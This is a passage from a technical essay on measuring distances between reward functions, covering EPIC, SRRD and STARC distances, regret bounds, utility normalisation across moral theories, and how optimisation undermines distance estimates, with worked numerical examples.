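If we shape R by Φ, the terms in Φ(s) and Φ(s′) cancel, but an amount remains:

E[γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄)].

To cancel each of these potentials, Nyanhongo and colleagues add the reward for leaving the corresponding set, since a shaped reward for leaving a state contains minus its potential. The additions are

E[γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

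These rewards introduce the potentials of the states where they end. S₅ and S₆ each appear twice with opposite signs, so the potentials cancel completely. The canonical form has eight terms, and SRRD is the Pearson distance between two such forms.

In the first six terms, counting R(s, a, s′) itself, each transition goes from a state to one that really follows it, so the file is likely to contain examples. The last two terms pair states that need not follow one another, but some of their transitions should still be in the file, because S₁ is part of S₄ and S₂ is part of S₃. When Nyanhongo and colleagues compare how much shaping survives in each method, they assume that the file lacks only a negligible share of the transitions between states that really follow one another, which would not be true of a very small file.

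SRRD largely avoids the mathematical objection to DARD because each of its added terms depends only on s, only on s′, or on neither. If S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution and there are no terminal states, the terms add up to potential shaping plus a constant, so the canonical reward is equivalent to the original. In a dataset of short episodes the two distributions differ, so the equivalence is only approximate. SRRD also doesn't remove next-state redistribution.

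The extra terms in DARD and SRRD take more computation. With N transitions to compare and K state–action samples for the averages, the number of operations grows like NK or K², whichever is larger, for EPIC, and like NK² for DARD and SRRD. For 1,024 transitions and 128 samples, that is about 130,000 operations for EPIC and 17 million for the other two.

### Later use

SRRD appears to be the newest general-purpose distance of this kind, but researchers still often use EPIC. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses EPIC to track how far successive versions of a designed reward are from a reference reward, with the sample sizes just mentioned. The transitions come from a policy that already performs the task well, so the distance reflects the states that a successful agent visits. Gleave and colleagues had recommended broader coverage, and the two-state example shows why. A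 perfect agent there goes to y and stays, and R is 1 on both moves. The canonical reward is therefore constant over the coverage distribution, so its correlation with any other reward is undefined.

EPIC can also serve as a training loss. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* trains a reward network on videos annotated with the subtask shown at each moment. Training minimises the EPIC distance between the network's reward and the rewards that the annotations define.

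The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. This avoids canonicalisation, and it means nobody has to write down the true reward. Rescaling the reward never changes its ranking, and shaping doesn't either if the process runs forever and all the behaviours have the same distribution of starting states. The coefficient can only detect disagreements about behaviours the person has ranked.

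Canonicalisation also discards differences between equivalent rewards that can greatly affect how quickly an agent learns. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) cites a finding by Müller and Kudenko that even adding a constant to the potential affects learning, although the best policy stays the same. In the two-state example, adding 4 to Φ in both states lowers every reward by 2, and all four distances treat the result as identical to the original. Nyanhongo and colleagues propose using reward distances to find easier substitutes for rewards that an agent rarely receives. A distance near zero can support the claim that a substitute is equivalent, but showing that it is easier to learn from requires a separate test.

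## If all sensible distances are equivalent, does the choice matter?

Anyone who uses a STARC distance has to choose a canonicalisation, a measure of size and a final distance. A theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows that any two reward distances with certain guarantees about regret agree up to constant factors. How much the choices matter therefore depends on how large those factors are.

### Sound and complete distances

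Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the learned one, and let J₁ and J₂ be the values they give to policies. As a share of the attainable true value, worst-case regret is

Reg(R₁, R₂) = max of (J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂)) / (max J₁ − min J₁), over all π₁ and π₂ with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁).

Skalse and colleagues call a pseudometric d sound if there is a number b, the same for all pairs of rewards, such that Reg(R₁, R₂) ≤ b·d(R₁, R₂). They call it complete if there is a positive number a such that Reg(R₁, R₂) ≥ a·d(R₁, R₂). (A complete distance must also be zero between two rewards that each give all policies the same value.)

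A distance can easily have one property without the other. A distance that is 0 between equivalent rewards and 1 between all others is sound, since regret never exceeds 1. A distance that is always 0 is complete. Neither distance would help anyone judge a learned reward, so a useful distance needs both properties.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance has both properties. They also prove that any two pseudometrics with both properties are bilipschitz equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant multiple of the other. The second proof is short. If d₁ is complete with constant a₁ and d₂ is sound with constant b₂, then

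a₁·d₁ ≤ Reg ≤ b₂·d₂,

so d₁ is at most b₂/a₁ times d₂. Exchanging the two distances gives the other direction.

### Regret as an angle

The two-state example from the previous section shows why a single distance can bound regret from above and below. Suppose the agent starts in x or y with equal probability. Let u be the discounted number of times it goes from x minus the discounted number of times it stays there, and let v be the same difference for y. A canonical reward (−p, p, −q, q) then gives a policy the value pu + qv, plus a constant. We can therefore draw every policy as a point (u, v) in the same plane as the rewards' arrows (p, q). Each arrow points in the direction that increases value fastest under its reward.

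| Policy | (u, v) | Value under R | Value under the arrival reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Go to y and stay there | (0.5, −1.5) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Go to x and stay there | (−1.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Always go | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

These four policies are the corners of a quadrilateral, and all other policies fill it. Moving at right angles to the arrow of the arrival reward keeps the arrival value the same but changes the value under R, because R's arrow points 63° away. The largest drop in value under R comes from moving from "go to y and stay there" to a policy that always leaves y and leaves x 40% of the time. Both policies have an arrival value of 0.5, but the value under R falls from 2 to 0.5. Since R's values range from 0 to 2, the worst-case regret is 0.75.

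For any angle θ up to 90°, a move that doesn't lower the learned value can lower the true value by at most the length of the move times the length of the true reward's arrow times sin θ. Let D be the greatest distance between two points of the policy set, and w the diameter of the largest ball that fits inside it. Then

(w/D)·sin θ ≤ Reg ≤ (D/w)·sin θ.

In the example, D is 2.83 and w is 1.94, so the lower bound on regret is 0.61 and the upper bound is 1.31. The actual regret, 0.75, lies between them, but the upper bound adds no information here because regret cannot exceed 1.

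Skalse and colleagues prove completeness in a similar way. They place a ball inside the set of occupancy measures and find two policies on opposite sides of it that the learned reward values equally. They show that every STARC distance is bilipschitz equivalent to the angle between the two rewards' projections onto this set.

### The same equivalence between distributions

Total variation and Wasserstein-1 are equivalent in the same sense on a finite set, where W lies between d_min·TV and diam·TV. For the journey with arrivals at −10, 0 and 30 minutes, these bounds are 10·TV and 40·TV, so knowing one distance gives the other to within a factor of four. On a line of N equally spaced points, this factor is N − 1, which grows without limit as N increases.

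Equivalent distances can also give different answers for how long a process takes. Gibbs and Su describe a random walk on the numbers 0 to p − 1, arranged in a circle. Each step doubles the current number, adds −1, 0 or 1 at random, and takes the remainder after division by p. They compare total variation with the discrepancy, which is the largest difference in probability over all closed balls (here, a number and its neighbours out to some distance). The discrepancy is at most total variation. A ball can contain a single number, so total variation is at most p/2 times the discrepancy, and the two are equivalent for every p.

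When p is one less than a power of two, total variation stays near 1 until about log p · log log p steps and then drops sharply. The discrepancy decays exponentially and is small after about log p steps. The factor p/2 between the two distances is large enough to allow this gap. Doubling keeps the walk close to powers of two, which are few in number but spread around the circle. That spread is enough to make the discrepancy small, but total variation stays near 1 until the walk covers most of the numbers.

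### EPIC's regret bound

EPIC came with a guarantee of its own. Gleave and colleagues proved that, with finitely many states and actions, following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true reward R loses at most

16·K·‖R‖₂·D_EPIC / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage distribution. K must be large enough that, at every time step, each transition's probability under either of the two best policies is at most K times its coverage probability. If coverage is uniform, K never needs to be more than |S|²|A|, the number of combinations of state, action and next state.

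The proof combines the largest probability ratio with the average absolute error, the same pair used earlier for best-of-n. The 16 is 4 × 2 × 2. The 4 is there because canonicalisation can make a reward up to four times as large, the first 2 because the error enters once for each of the two policies, and the second 2 because EPIC is half the distance between the normalised rewards.

For R and the arrival reward in the two-state example, with uniform coverage, K is 8, ‖R‖₂ is 0.71 and the EPIC distance is 0.53. These values give a bound of 95 on the loss, although no policy can lose more than 2 and the actual loss is 1. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.2, a tenth of the range, would require an EPIC distance below about 0.001. In the 10 × 10 grid from the previous section, K could be as large as 40,000.

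K would be smaller if the coverage matched the best policies' behavior more closely, but nobody knows those policies in advance. Gleave and colleagues note that even without knowing them, leaving out unlikely or impossible transitions reduces K.

### Why EPIC is not sound

Skalse and colleagues extend EPIC's bound from best policies to any pair of policies ranked by the learned reward. They also prove that EPIC is unsound in every environment. The two results are compatible because EPIC's bound is proportional to the size of the reward, while soundness requires a bound proportional to the range of attainable value. A reward can be very large even when policies differ little in value.

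We can see this by comparing R with its opposite, −R. We add 100 to both rewards for choosing "stay" and ending in the other state, and subtract 100 from both for choosing "go" and ending in the same state. Neither transition can happen, so the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders and the worst-case regret is 1. But EPIC's canonicalisation keeps the added numbers, which dominate both rewards. The correlation between the rewards rises to 0.9999, so the EPIC distance falls from 1 to 0.007.

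EPIC's bound remains true because ‖R‖₂ has risen to 71. The bound is 128, and adding larger numbers would not change it, since ‖R‖₂ grows as fast as the distance shrinks. For anyone deciding whether to use a learned reward, the attainable range, here 2, seems the better yardstick. The size of R is a reasonable substitute only if it roughly tracks that range, which EPIC does not ensure.

EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose one reward gives 1 for taking a certain action in state s₁ and staying there, and 0.1 for taking it and moving to s₂. A second reward swaps these numbers, and both are zero everywhere else. Under either reward, a policy does better the more often it takes that action in s₁, whatever the transition probabilities. The two rewards therefore always rank policies the same way, but their EPIC distance is positive.

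### How large the constants can be

The proofs that STARC distances are sound and complete show that the constants a and b exist. They rely on the fact that any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are within constant factors of each other, and these factors usually depend on the number of dimensions.

For a single choice among N outcomes, the set of all probability distributions has a greatest width of √2, but the largest ball inside it has a diameter of only about 2/N. So the factor D/w grows with N, at about 0.7N.

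That factor comes from a rough bound, so we should check whether the gap appears with real errors. Suppose that half of N outcomes are worth 1 and the other half are worth −1. One learned objective values every outcome correctly except for one bad outcome, which it values at 1. Another makes a small error of 2/√N on every outcome, valuing half of the good outcomes and half of the bad ones too highly and the rest too low. We can treat choosing among the outcomes as an environment with one state and N actions, and use the STARC distance that subtracts each objective's mean, divides by its Euclidean length and takes half the Euclidean distance between the results.

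| Number of outcomes | Distance from the truth (both) | Regret, one large error | Regret, many small errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 10^470 | 10^−235 | 1 | 2 × 10^−235 |

The two learned objectives are practically the same distance from the truth, but the first allows a switch from the best outcome to the worst, while the second is almost harmless. The last row corresponds roughly to the number of possible answers of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. The constant b must then be at least 10^235, so the theorem would guarantee a regret below 10% only for distances below 10^−236, which no measurement could establish.

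Weighting the outcomes by a reference distribution makes the distance easier to estimate, but the constant then depends on the probability of the rarest outcome. The standard deviation has the same problem in the four-outcome example.

### A distance whose constants do not grow

The constants need not depend on the number of outcomes if we measure everything in units of attainable value. Skalse and colleagues show that max J − min J is a norm on canonical rewards, so a STARC distance can use it both for normalising and for the final measurement. For each policy, let

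Δ(π) = J₁(π)/(max J₁ − min J₁) − J₂(π)/(max J₂ − min J₂),

and let d be the largest value of Δ minus the smallest. Then, in every finite environment where both rewards distinguish between policies,

d/2 ≤ Reg ≤ d.

The upper bound is the inequality that opened our discussion of error and loss: the true loss is at most the change in the error. For the lower bound, scale both rewards to have an attainable range of 1. By the definition of d, there is some switch of policy after which the true value has changed by d less than the learned value has. There are two cases:

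- If the learned value falls by g in this switch, add g times the switch from the learned reward's worst policy to its best. This restores the learned value and raises the true value by at most g.
- If the learned value rises by g, add g times the switch from the truly best policy to the truly worst. This lowers the true value by g and the learned value by at most g.

In both cases the learned value does not fall, while the true value falls by at least d. Dividing the combined switch by 1 + g turns it into a switch between two actual mixtures of policies. Because 1 + g is at most 2, this switch still lowers the true value by at least d/2.

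In the two-state example, this distance between R and the arrival reward is 1, and the regret of 0.75 lies between 0.5 and 1. In the example with N outcomes, the distance is 1 for the single large error and less than 4/√N for the many small ones, so it distinguishes the two learned objectives at any N.

The drawback of d is that computing it requires solving six optimisation problems, to find the best and worst policies for the true reward, the learned reward and the scaled difference between them. A Euclidean distance avoids this work, but its guarantee weakens as the environment grows.

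### Infinitely many outcomes

With infinitely many outcomes, norms need not be equivalent. Suppose the outcomes are the points between 0 and 1, and the true objective at each point x is x. Suppose also that the learned objective adds a triangular error that peaks at a height of 1 at x = 0.25 and has a half-width of 1/n.

| n | Mean square of the error | Largest error | Steepest slope of the error |
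|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.067 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.00067 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000067 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

As n grows, the mean square, 2/(3n), goes to zero, while the largest error stays the same and the slope grows without limit. No constant factor can connect these three measures. The learned objective is highest at x = 0.25, with a value of 1.25, so maximising it loses 0.75 of the true range for every n in the table, even though a distance based on mean squares would go to zero.

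Gleave and colleagues identify the same difficulty for EPIC. In a continuous environment, the best policy may visit only a thin set of transitions that has probability zero under the coverage distribution. We could change the rewards on that set arbitrarily without changing the EPIC distance. Their solution is to assume that the rewards have no slope steeper than L. The bound on the loss becomes

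16·‖R‖₂·( α·D_EPIC/(1 − γ) + L·Σ γ^t·B(t) ).

B(t) is a relaxed Wasserstein distance between the coverage distribution and the transitions that the best policies make at step t, using whichever of the two policies is further away. It is the smallest average distance we have to move the policy's probability if each transition can receive up to α times its coverage probability. With α = 1, this is the ordinary Wasserstein-1 distance. A larger α makes B(t) smaller but increases the first term. If the finite condition holds for some K, choosing α = K makes B(t) zero and recovers the finite bound.

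In the proof, L limits the slopes of the rewards after canonicalisation and normalisation. Any fixed L excludes the tents once n is large enough, so the theorem assumes that such errors do not occur. Low error on samples can't establish L for a reward given by a neural network, so someone would have to establish it separately.

The second term in the bound also stays positive when the EPIC distance is zero. Gleave and colleagues therefore add another theorem showing that regret goes to zero as the EPIC distance does. The theorem requires that finitely many balls of any given size can cover the space of transitions, and that the coverage density is above some positive number everywhere. Each individual transition must also have probability zero under the policies, which excludes a deterministic policy that starts from a fixed state in a deterministic environment.

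The theorem gives no rate, and the rate can be very slow when there are many dimensions. With uniform coverage of k dimensions, a tent of height h and fixed slope has a root mean square proportional to h^(1 + k/2). Skalse and colleagues tried their distance on Reacher, a simulated robot arm with 11 numbers in its state and 2 in its action. A reward that depends on the state, the action and the next state can therefore depend on 24 numbers. Halving the largest possible error would then require the root mean square to be 2^13, or about 8,000, times smaller.

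### "Essentially a complete answer"

Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have given "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between reward functions. For a fixed, finite environment, they convincingly establish which rewards should be at distance zero and that any sound and complete distance goes to zero exactly when worst-case regret does. Total variation and Wasserstein-1 on a finite set agree in the same limited way about which sequences converge.

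However, people who evaluate a learned reward usually have one reward and one number, and what that number means depends on the constants. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how wrong a model of someone's behaviour can be before the reward inferred from that behaviour is more than ε from the truth. They want a distance that is small if and only if the learned reward is safe to optimise, and for some results they use the STARC distance based on Euclidean length. With ε = 0.1, both learned objectives in the example with 100 outcomes would pass under this distance, including the one with a worst-case regret of 1. That objective would fail under the distance based on attainable value.

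The choice also matters in practice. In random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, Skalse and colleagues tested 36 STARC distances with the same canonicalisation but different norms. All 36 are equivalent by the theorem, but their correlations with regret ranged from 0.71 to 0.87. The researchers describe these experiments as indicative, not conclusive, about which STARC distance works best, and they leave continuous and multi-agent environments to later work.

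It also notes that its definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances. This qualifies the uniqueness theorem, because its proof compares both distances with the same regret. If we counted only the loss from fully optimising the learned reward, then for two rewards with the same best policies, optimising either would cause no regret under the other, and a complete distance between them would have to be zero. STARC distances can be positive in such cases, as with the user and the agent who agree about A but not about B and C. Anyone choosing a distance by its guarantees therefore has to decide first which losses to count.

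## Where does the likeness between distributions and objectives fail?

### Choosing a unit

Probabilities always sum to one, so a probability of 0.2 means the same thing in every distribution, and total variation can subtract Q from P directly. Utilities have no shared scale, because their zero and unit are arbitrary. We therefore have to put two objectives on a common scale before comparing them, and the distance we measure depends on how we rescale them.

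Economists have the same problem when they add up different people's utilities. So does anyone who is unsure which moral theory is true and weighs the theories by their credibility, because they must compare how much is at stake in each. One old proposal sets every theory's best option to 1 and its worst to 0, which equalises their ranges. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord) studies both cases and argues for equalising the variance instead.

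In their case against equalizing ranges, Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. The second theory puts almost every option on one of two levels, permissible or wrong. If the two theories have equal ranges, one lie is as bad on the second as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the first. So Sophie must not lie, even if her credence in the second theory falls to 0.000001%.

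Variance avoids this because it depends on all the options, not just the two extremes. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted options. One theory puts half of them at 1 and half at −1, for a standard deviation of 1. Another puts one option at 1, one at −1 and the rest at 0, for a standard deviation of 0.045. Both have a range of 2. Equalising the variance stretches the second theory by a factor of 22, so its two extreme options then count for much more than any option in the first.

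MacAskill and colleagues also argue more formally, from the idea that equally credible theories should have an equal say. One way to define this is to place every theory at the same distance from the indifferent theory, which values all options equally. Euclidean distance then gives all theories the same variance, the sum of absolute differences gives them the same mean absolute deviation from the median, and the largest difference gives them the same range. We can't use this argument to choose a distance between objectives, because it needs one to begin with. MacAskill and colleagues favour Euclidean distance because it treats all directions alike, but they concede that it isn't obviously correct.

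In a second argument, a theory's voting power is how much a small increase in its credence improves the expected outcome by that theory's own standard. Equalising voting power again leads to variance. Counting only how often the theory changes the decision leads to a different measure, the average difference between two randomly chosen options. The case for variance is tentative, and *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on joint work with the same three philosophers, says that "in a certain sense, this work failed" to find a principled normalisation.

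Someone evaluating a learned objective has no reason to give it an equal say with the true one. The purpose of the unit here is to tell large losses from small ones, and Skalse and colleagues use the attainable range because losing ε is serious if little more than ε was available. But the complaint about extremes still applies:

| | Good result | Bad result | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | about ½ | about ½ | 10^−8 |
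| True objective U | 1 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Learned objective V | 0 | 1 | −1,000 |

V gets every ordinary choice wrong, but the distance based on attainable value is only 0.002 out of a possible 2, because V is right about the catastrophe, which accounts for nearly all of the range. The correlation under the reference distribution is −0.92, which gives a Pearson distance of 0.98 out of 1.

Both numbers are reasonable measures, the first of how much of what could go wrong V would allow, and the second of how V does on ordinary outcomes. If another safeguard already rules out the catastrophe, we should leave that outcome out of the range, which raises the first distance to its maximum of 2.

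We also have to decide which choices to include when we set the unit. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish narrow methods, which set a new unit for every decision, from broad ones, which set one unit for all the decisions a person might face. Narrow methods can lead to cycles. Suppose three equally credible theories rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. When only two options are available, a narrow method makes the difference between them the same size under every theory, so the majority wins. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

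Dividing regret by the range attainable in one environment is a narrow method. Cycles aren't a concern when we only compare two objectives, but the philosophers' other objection still applies, that narrow methods cannot treat some decisions as more important than others. Losing a cent and losing a life both count as a regret of 1 if nothing else was at stake. Broad methods avoid this, but as the philosophers acknowledge, they are much harder to use because we rarely know how an option compares with all possible options.

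### Nearly indifferent objectives

Normalising also creates a jump that has no counterpart among distributions. If we multiply an objective U by a smaller and smaller positive number ε, both εU and −εU approach the indifferent objective, which is zero everywhere. But they rank everything in opposite orders, so after normalisation they remain as far apart as two objectives can be until ε reaches zero, when they become identical. A probability distribution can't shrink to zero, because its total is always one.

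The usual solution is to leave the indifferent objective unnormalised. MacAskill and colleagues do this for moral theories, because a theory that is indifferent between all options can't affect any decision. This solves the problem for exact indifference, but nearly indifferent objectives still cause difficulties.

Skalse (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that if behaviour changes continuously with the reward, as a softmax policy does, a tiny error in observing behaviour can turn the reward inferred from it into its opposite. This is because people with rewards εR and −εR behave almost identically when ε is small. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because we can add the same large potential shaping to both εR and −εR, which makes them as large as we like without changing how they rank policies.

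One defence of the jump is that regret behaves the same way. Someone whose objective is εU but who follows −εU loses everything that was available. If we think such losses are too small to matter, we could divide by the attainable range or by a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. That would remove the jump, but we would have to express the minimum in a meaningful unit, such as money, and objectives have no built-in unit.

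### Which objective replaces which

Suppose three outcomes have values U = (1, 0.9, 0) and V = (0, 1, 0.9). Maximising V selects the second outcome, which loses only 0.1 of U. Maximising U selects the first outcome, which loses 1 of V, the entire range. V is therefore a good substitute for U and U is a very poor substitute for V, but a symmetric distance has to assign the same number to both cases.

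Like regret, KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and statisticians choose the order by asking which distribution describes the data. We usually know which objective is true and which is learned, so it seems natural to measure only the regret, under the true objective, from optimizing the learned one.

Regret from full optimisation doesn't obey the triangle inequality. A third objective, W = (0, 0.9, 1), shows this. Following the stand-in V loses 0.1 of the true objective U, and following W loses 0.1 of V. But following W loses all of U, because the best outcome under W is the worst under U. Anyone who compared W only with V would wrongly conclude that W was safe.

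Worst-case regret, which also includes switches between imperfect policies, is much closer to symmetric. For U and V, it is 1 in both directions. For example, V is higher for the third outcome than for the first, and switching from the first to the third takes U from its best value to its worst. As shown in the previous section, worst-case regret lies between d/2 and d, where d is the distance based on attainable value. Since d is symmetric, the two directions can differ by at most a factor of two. The triangle inequality also holds up to a factor of two.

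So the extreme asymmetry appears only if we measure just the loss at the learned objective's optimum. This is the right measure when we know the optimiser will reach that optimum and the available outcomes won't change. A symmetric distance is better suited to benchmarks that rely on a stand-in, and to comparing several learned objectives when we don't know which is closest to the truth.

### Merging outcomes

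Suppose a railway records only whether passengers arrived late, so that "early" and "on time" become one outcome. In the journey example, the KL divergence between bus and train falls from 0.191 to 0.154 and chi-squared from 0.5 to 0.44, while total variation stays at 0.2. Merging outcomes never increases an f-divergence, because it can only discard information that helps tell the distributions apart. This is the data-processing inequality, which also covers processing that adds randomness.

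A related requirement singles out one way to measure small differences. If v(x) is a small change in the probability p(x) of each outcome, then KL and chi-squared are both approximately proportional to

Σ v(x)²/p(x).

This is the Fisher–Rao metric, or Fisher information metric. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) states Chentsov's theorem for Riemannian metrics, which measure small changes by a formula quadratic in v. By the theorem, Fisher–Rao is the only such metric, up to a constant factor, that stays the same when we split outcomes in fixed proportions.

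For example, we could toss a fair coin after every on-time arrival and record "on time, heads" and "on time, tails" as separate outcomes. The coin adds no information about the bus or the train. Each of these outcomes has probability p/2 and changes by v/2, so together they contribute 2 × (v/2)²/(p/2) = v²/p, the same as before. Under the raw squared distance, the contribution would fall from v² to v²/2.

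The data-processing inequality leads to the same metric. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) proves that, for finite sets of outcomes and under a continuity condition, Fisher–Rao is, up to a constant factor, the only quadratic measure that never grows under processing. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) notes that a version of this result is equivalent to Chentsov's theorem.

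The theorem does not, however, settle whether to use KL or chi-squared, which agree for small changes except for a constant factor but differ for larger ones. The usual version also requires invariance under every summary of the data that preserves all the information about which distribution produced them. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) argues that this requirement is too strong for exponential families, a class of models that includes the normal distributions, and that it is more natural to require invariance only under the standard summaries.

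Objectives behave differently when we merge outcomes. The natural value for a merged outcome is the average of its parts under the reference distribution. Here are two objectives on four equally likely outcomes, before and after we merge them in pairs:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 and 2 merged | 3 and 4 merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4 | −2 | 2 | −4 | 1 | −1 |
| V | 2 | −4 | 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

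The correlation is 0.8 before merging and −1 afterwards, so the Pearson distance grows from 0.32 to 1. Outcomes 1 and 2 could be a good and a bad evening at one restaurant, and outcomes 3 and 4 the same at another. Under both U and V, a good evening is worth 6 more than a bad one, which accounts for most of the correlation. But a customer can choose only the restaurant, and U and V rank the two restaurants in opposite order.

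The growth comes entirely from the normalisation. The error U − V has a standard deviation of 2 both before and after merging, and averaging can never increase an error's standard deviation or range. But the standard deviation of U shrinks from 3.16 to 1. The actual loss from choosing the wrong restaurant is 2 in both cases, but after merging, 2 is the most that the choice can lose.

If we fix the unit in advance, errors obey a form of the data-processing inequality. If we instead measure losses as a share of what is attainable, the distance should grow, because the customer has less control. We should then compare the objectives across the options the optimiser can choose between, since a high correlation across single outcomes may come from differences that nobody can control.

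It is still useful to require that splitting an outcome doesn't change the distance between objectives. If we split an outcome into two copies with the same value and divide its reference probability between them, the standard deviation and the range of the error stay the same. Unweighted Euclidean distances can change. For example, the unweighted Pearson distance between U = (1, 0, 0) and V = (0, 1, 0) is 0.87, but it falls to 0.71 if we list the third outcome 98 times instead of once. The requirement therefore counts against unweighted distances, but it doesn't help us choose between the standard deviation and the range.

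### One environment or all of them

KL divergence and total variation depend only on the two distributions being compared, but a distance between reward functions may also depend on the environment. Researchers disagree about whether it should.

Gleave and colleagues want a distance that remains informative when the environment changes, but they point out that no such distance can bound regret from below in every environment. In their example, the environment always moves to a random state, whatever the agent does. If rewards depend only on the states, all policies have the same value, so regret is zero however different the two rewards are.

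Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC and similar distances still give an upper bound relative to the size of the reward, with the same constant for all transition probabilities and starting states.

Skalse and colleagues don't consider their distances' dependence on the environment a serious limitation. The distances only require sampling transitions, which is always possible in reinforcement learning, and for a new environment we can use the new transitions. This is a good answer if we know where the agent will operate and can sample transitions there before using the reward.

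A distance between reward functions measured in the training environment may give no information about how much they differ in another environment. Skalse proves that two rewards equivalent in one environment can differ arbitrarily in another wherever the transition probabilities differ. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability during training. One reward function gives 0 for both states, and another gives 5,000 for the first and −5,000 for the second. The action's expected reward is 0 under both functions. If the first state's probability later falls to 0.4, the expected reward is still 0 under the first function but −1,000 under the second.

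Skalse suggests that this might be less of a problem if rewards could not depend on the next state, because redistribution would then be impossible. But that restriction wouldn't remove the dependence on the environment. We could still shape a reward and replace the next state's potential with its average under the training environment's transition probabilities. The resulting reward depends only on the current state and action, and ranks policies correctly in training but not necessarily elsewhere.

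Two rewards can agree in every environment without being shaped and scaled copies of each other. The previous section's pair does this by swapping 1 and 0.1 between an action's two possible results and giving zero everywhere else. Their agreement is easily broken, though. If both rewards also gave 0.5 for a second action, and the first action always led to the first result, the first action would be better under one reward and the second would be better under the other.

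In the original example, the two rewards rank the results differently, but no policy can choose between the results because the environment determines them. Skalse describes a stricter standard that rules out this difference too. It requires both rewards to give the same ranking of all probability distributions over trajectories from the same starting state, which guarantees agreement in all environments. Only shaping and positive scaling meet this standard, so these are the changes that EPIC ignores.

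We still don't know exactly when two rewards rank policies the same way in every environment. Skalse also leaves open when two rewards have the same best policies in every environment. It is easy to check that the best policies differ in a given environment, but we don't know how hard it is to find such an environment. For a single environment, the known conditions for two rewards to have the same best policies are complicated, and a simpler version might lead to less strict distances. Someone would still have to turn any of these conditions into a distance, and then extend the theory to several agents or to an agent that sees only part of the state.

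Distances between distributions also depend on something outside the two objects being compared, so the contrast with reward functions is smaller than it first appears. An integral probability metric uses a chosen class of functions, and Wasserstein-1 also needs a distance between outcomes, which the distributions don't supply. For reward functions, the environment has the corresponding role, since it determines which distributions over steps we can use to compare them. But a statistician can choose the class of functions to suit the problem, while an evaluator has to predict the environment.

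### Judgements instead of samples

Statisticians can usually sample from both distributions they want to compare. With objectives, we can query the learned one as often as we like, but outside artificial tests, nobody can look up the true value of an outcome. We have only people's choices, ratings and demonstrations, and to interpret them we need a model of how behaviour depends on what people want.

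With unlimited data, how close the inferred reward gets to the true one depends on this model of the person's behaviour. Skalse's thesis includes a proof, done with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, that if someone follows a softmax policy of a known form, their behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, so the inferred reward is at a STARC distance of zero from the true one. If the person always acts optimally, we learn which policies are best but usually not how the others rank, so the distance may be large.

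Both results assume that the model is exactly right. Skalse proves that even a slightly wrong discount factor rules out any guarantee that the learned objective is less than half the maximum distance from the true one, except in certain trivial environments. This holds for models whose predictions are unaffected by potential shaping, including the softmax model. Wrong transition probabilities can have the same effect. More data will not correct either error, whereas the sampling error in an estimate of MMD shrinks as the sample grows.

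Gleave and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for when the true reward is unavailable. We could train reward models with different methods or data and group them by their distances from each other. They argue that larger groups are more likely to be correct, since several methods arrived at a similar result. They also suggest that studying the inside of one model could provide some guarantees about the others in its group. The argument from group size works only to the extent that the models make independent mistakes. If all the data come from people with the same bias, the largest group may share it.

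We can also treat people's judgements as the distribution of interest. We sample from it by repeatedly asking people to compare pairs of answers, and we can use KL divergence to measure how well a reward model predicts it. The usual statistical guarantees then apply, but only to the judgements. If people consistently prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, a model that predicts their choices perfectly has a divergence of zero, even though it rewards answers they would reject if they knew the facts.

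## Which distance still means something once the learned objective is optimised?

Training a system on a learned objective moves its behaviour towards outcomes that score highly, which may have been rare or absent when people gave their judgements. A distance that averages the disagreement between two objectives has to weight the outcomes, and optimisation makes those weights out of date. In the four-outcome example, the true and learned objectives have a correlation of 0.93 under the reference distribution. Under the learned objective's softmax policy, the correlation falls to 0.17 with β = 0.5 and −0.85 with β = 1.

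### Which behaviour should set the weights?

We could weight every outcome, or every combination of state and action, equally. The ordinary angle between two rewards already does this, because it uses Euclidean length. One advantage is that rewards that agree under uniform weights agree across most states and actions, including many that the current policy never reaches. But uniform weights are arbitrary, because the distance changes if we list the same outcome several times. They can also put nearly all the weight on outcomes nobody cares about. Almost every sequence of 100 tokens is gibberish, so a uniformly weighted correlation between two reward models would mostly compare how they score gibberish.

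Weighting by the reference policy avoids this, and people can check the learned objective on samples from that policy. However, a sample may contain none of the rare outcomes that an optimiser will find.

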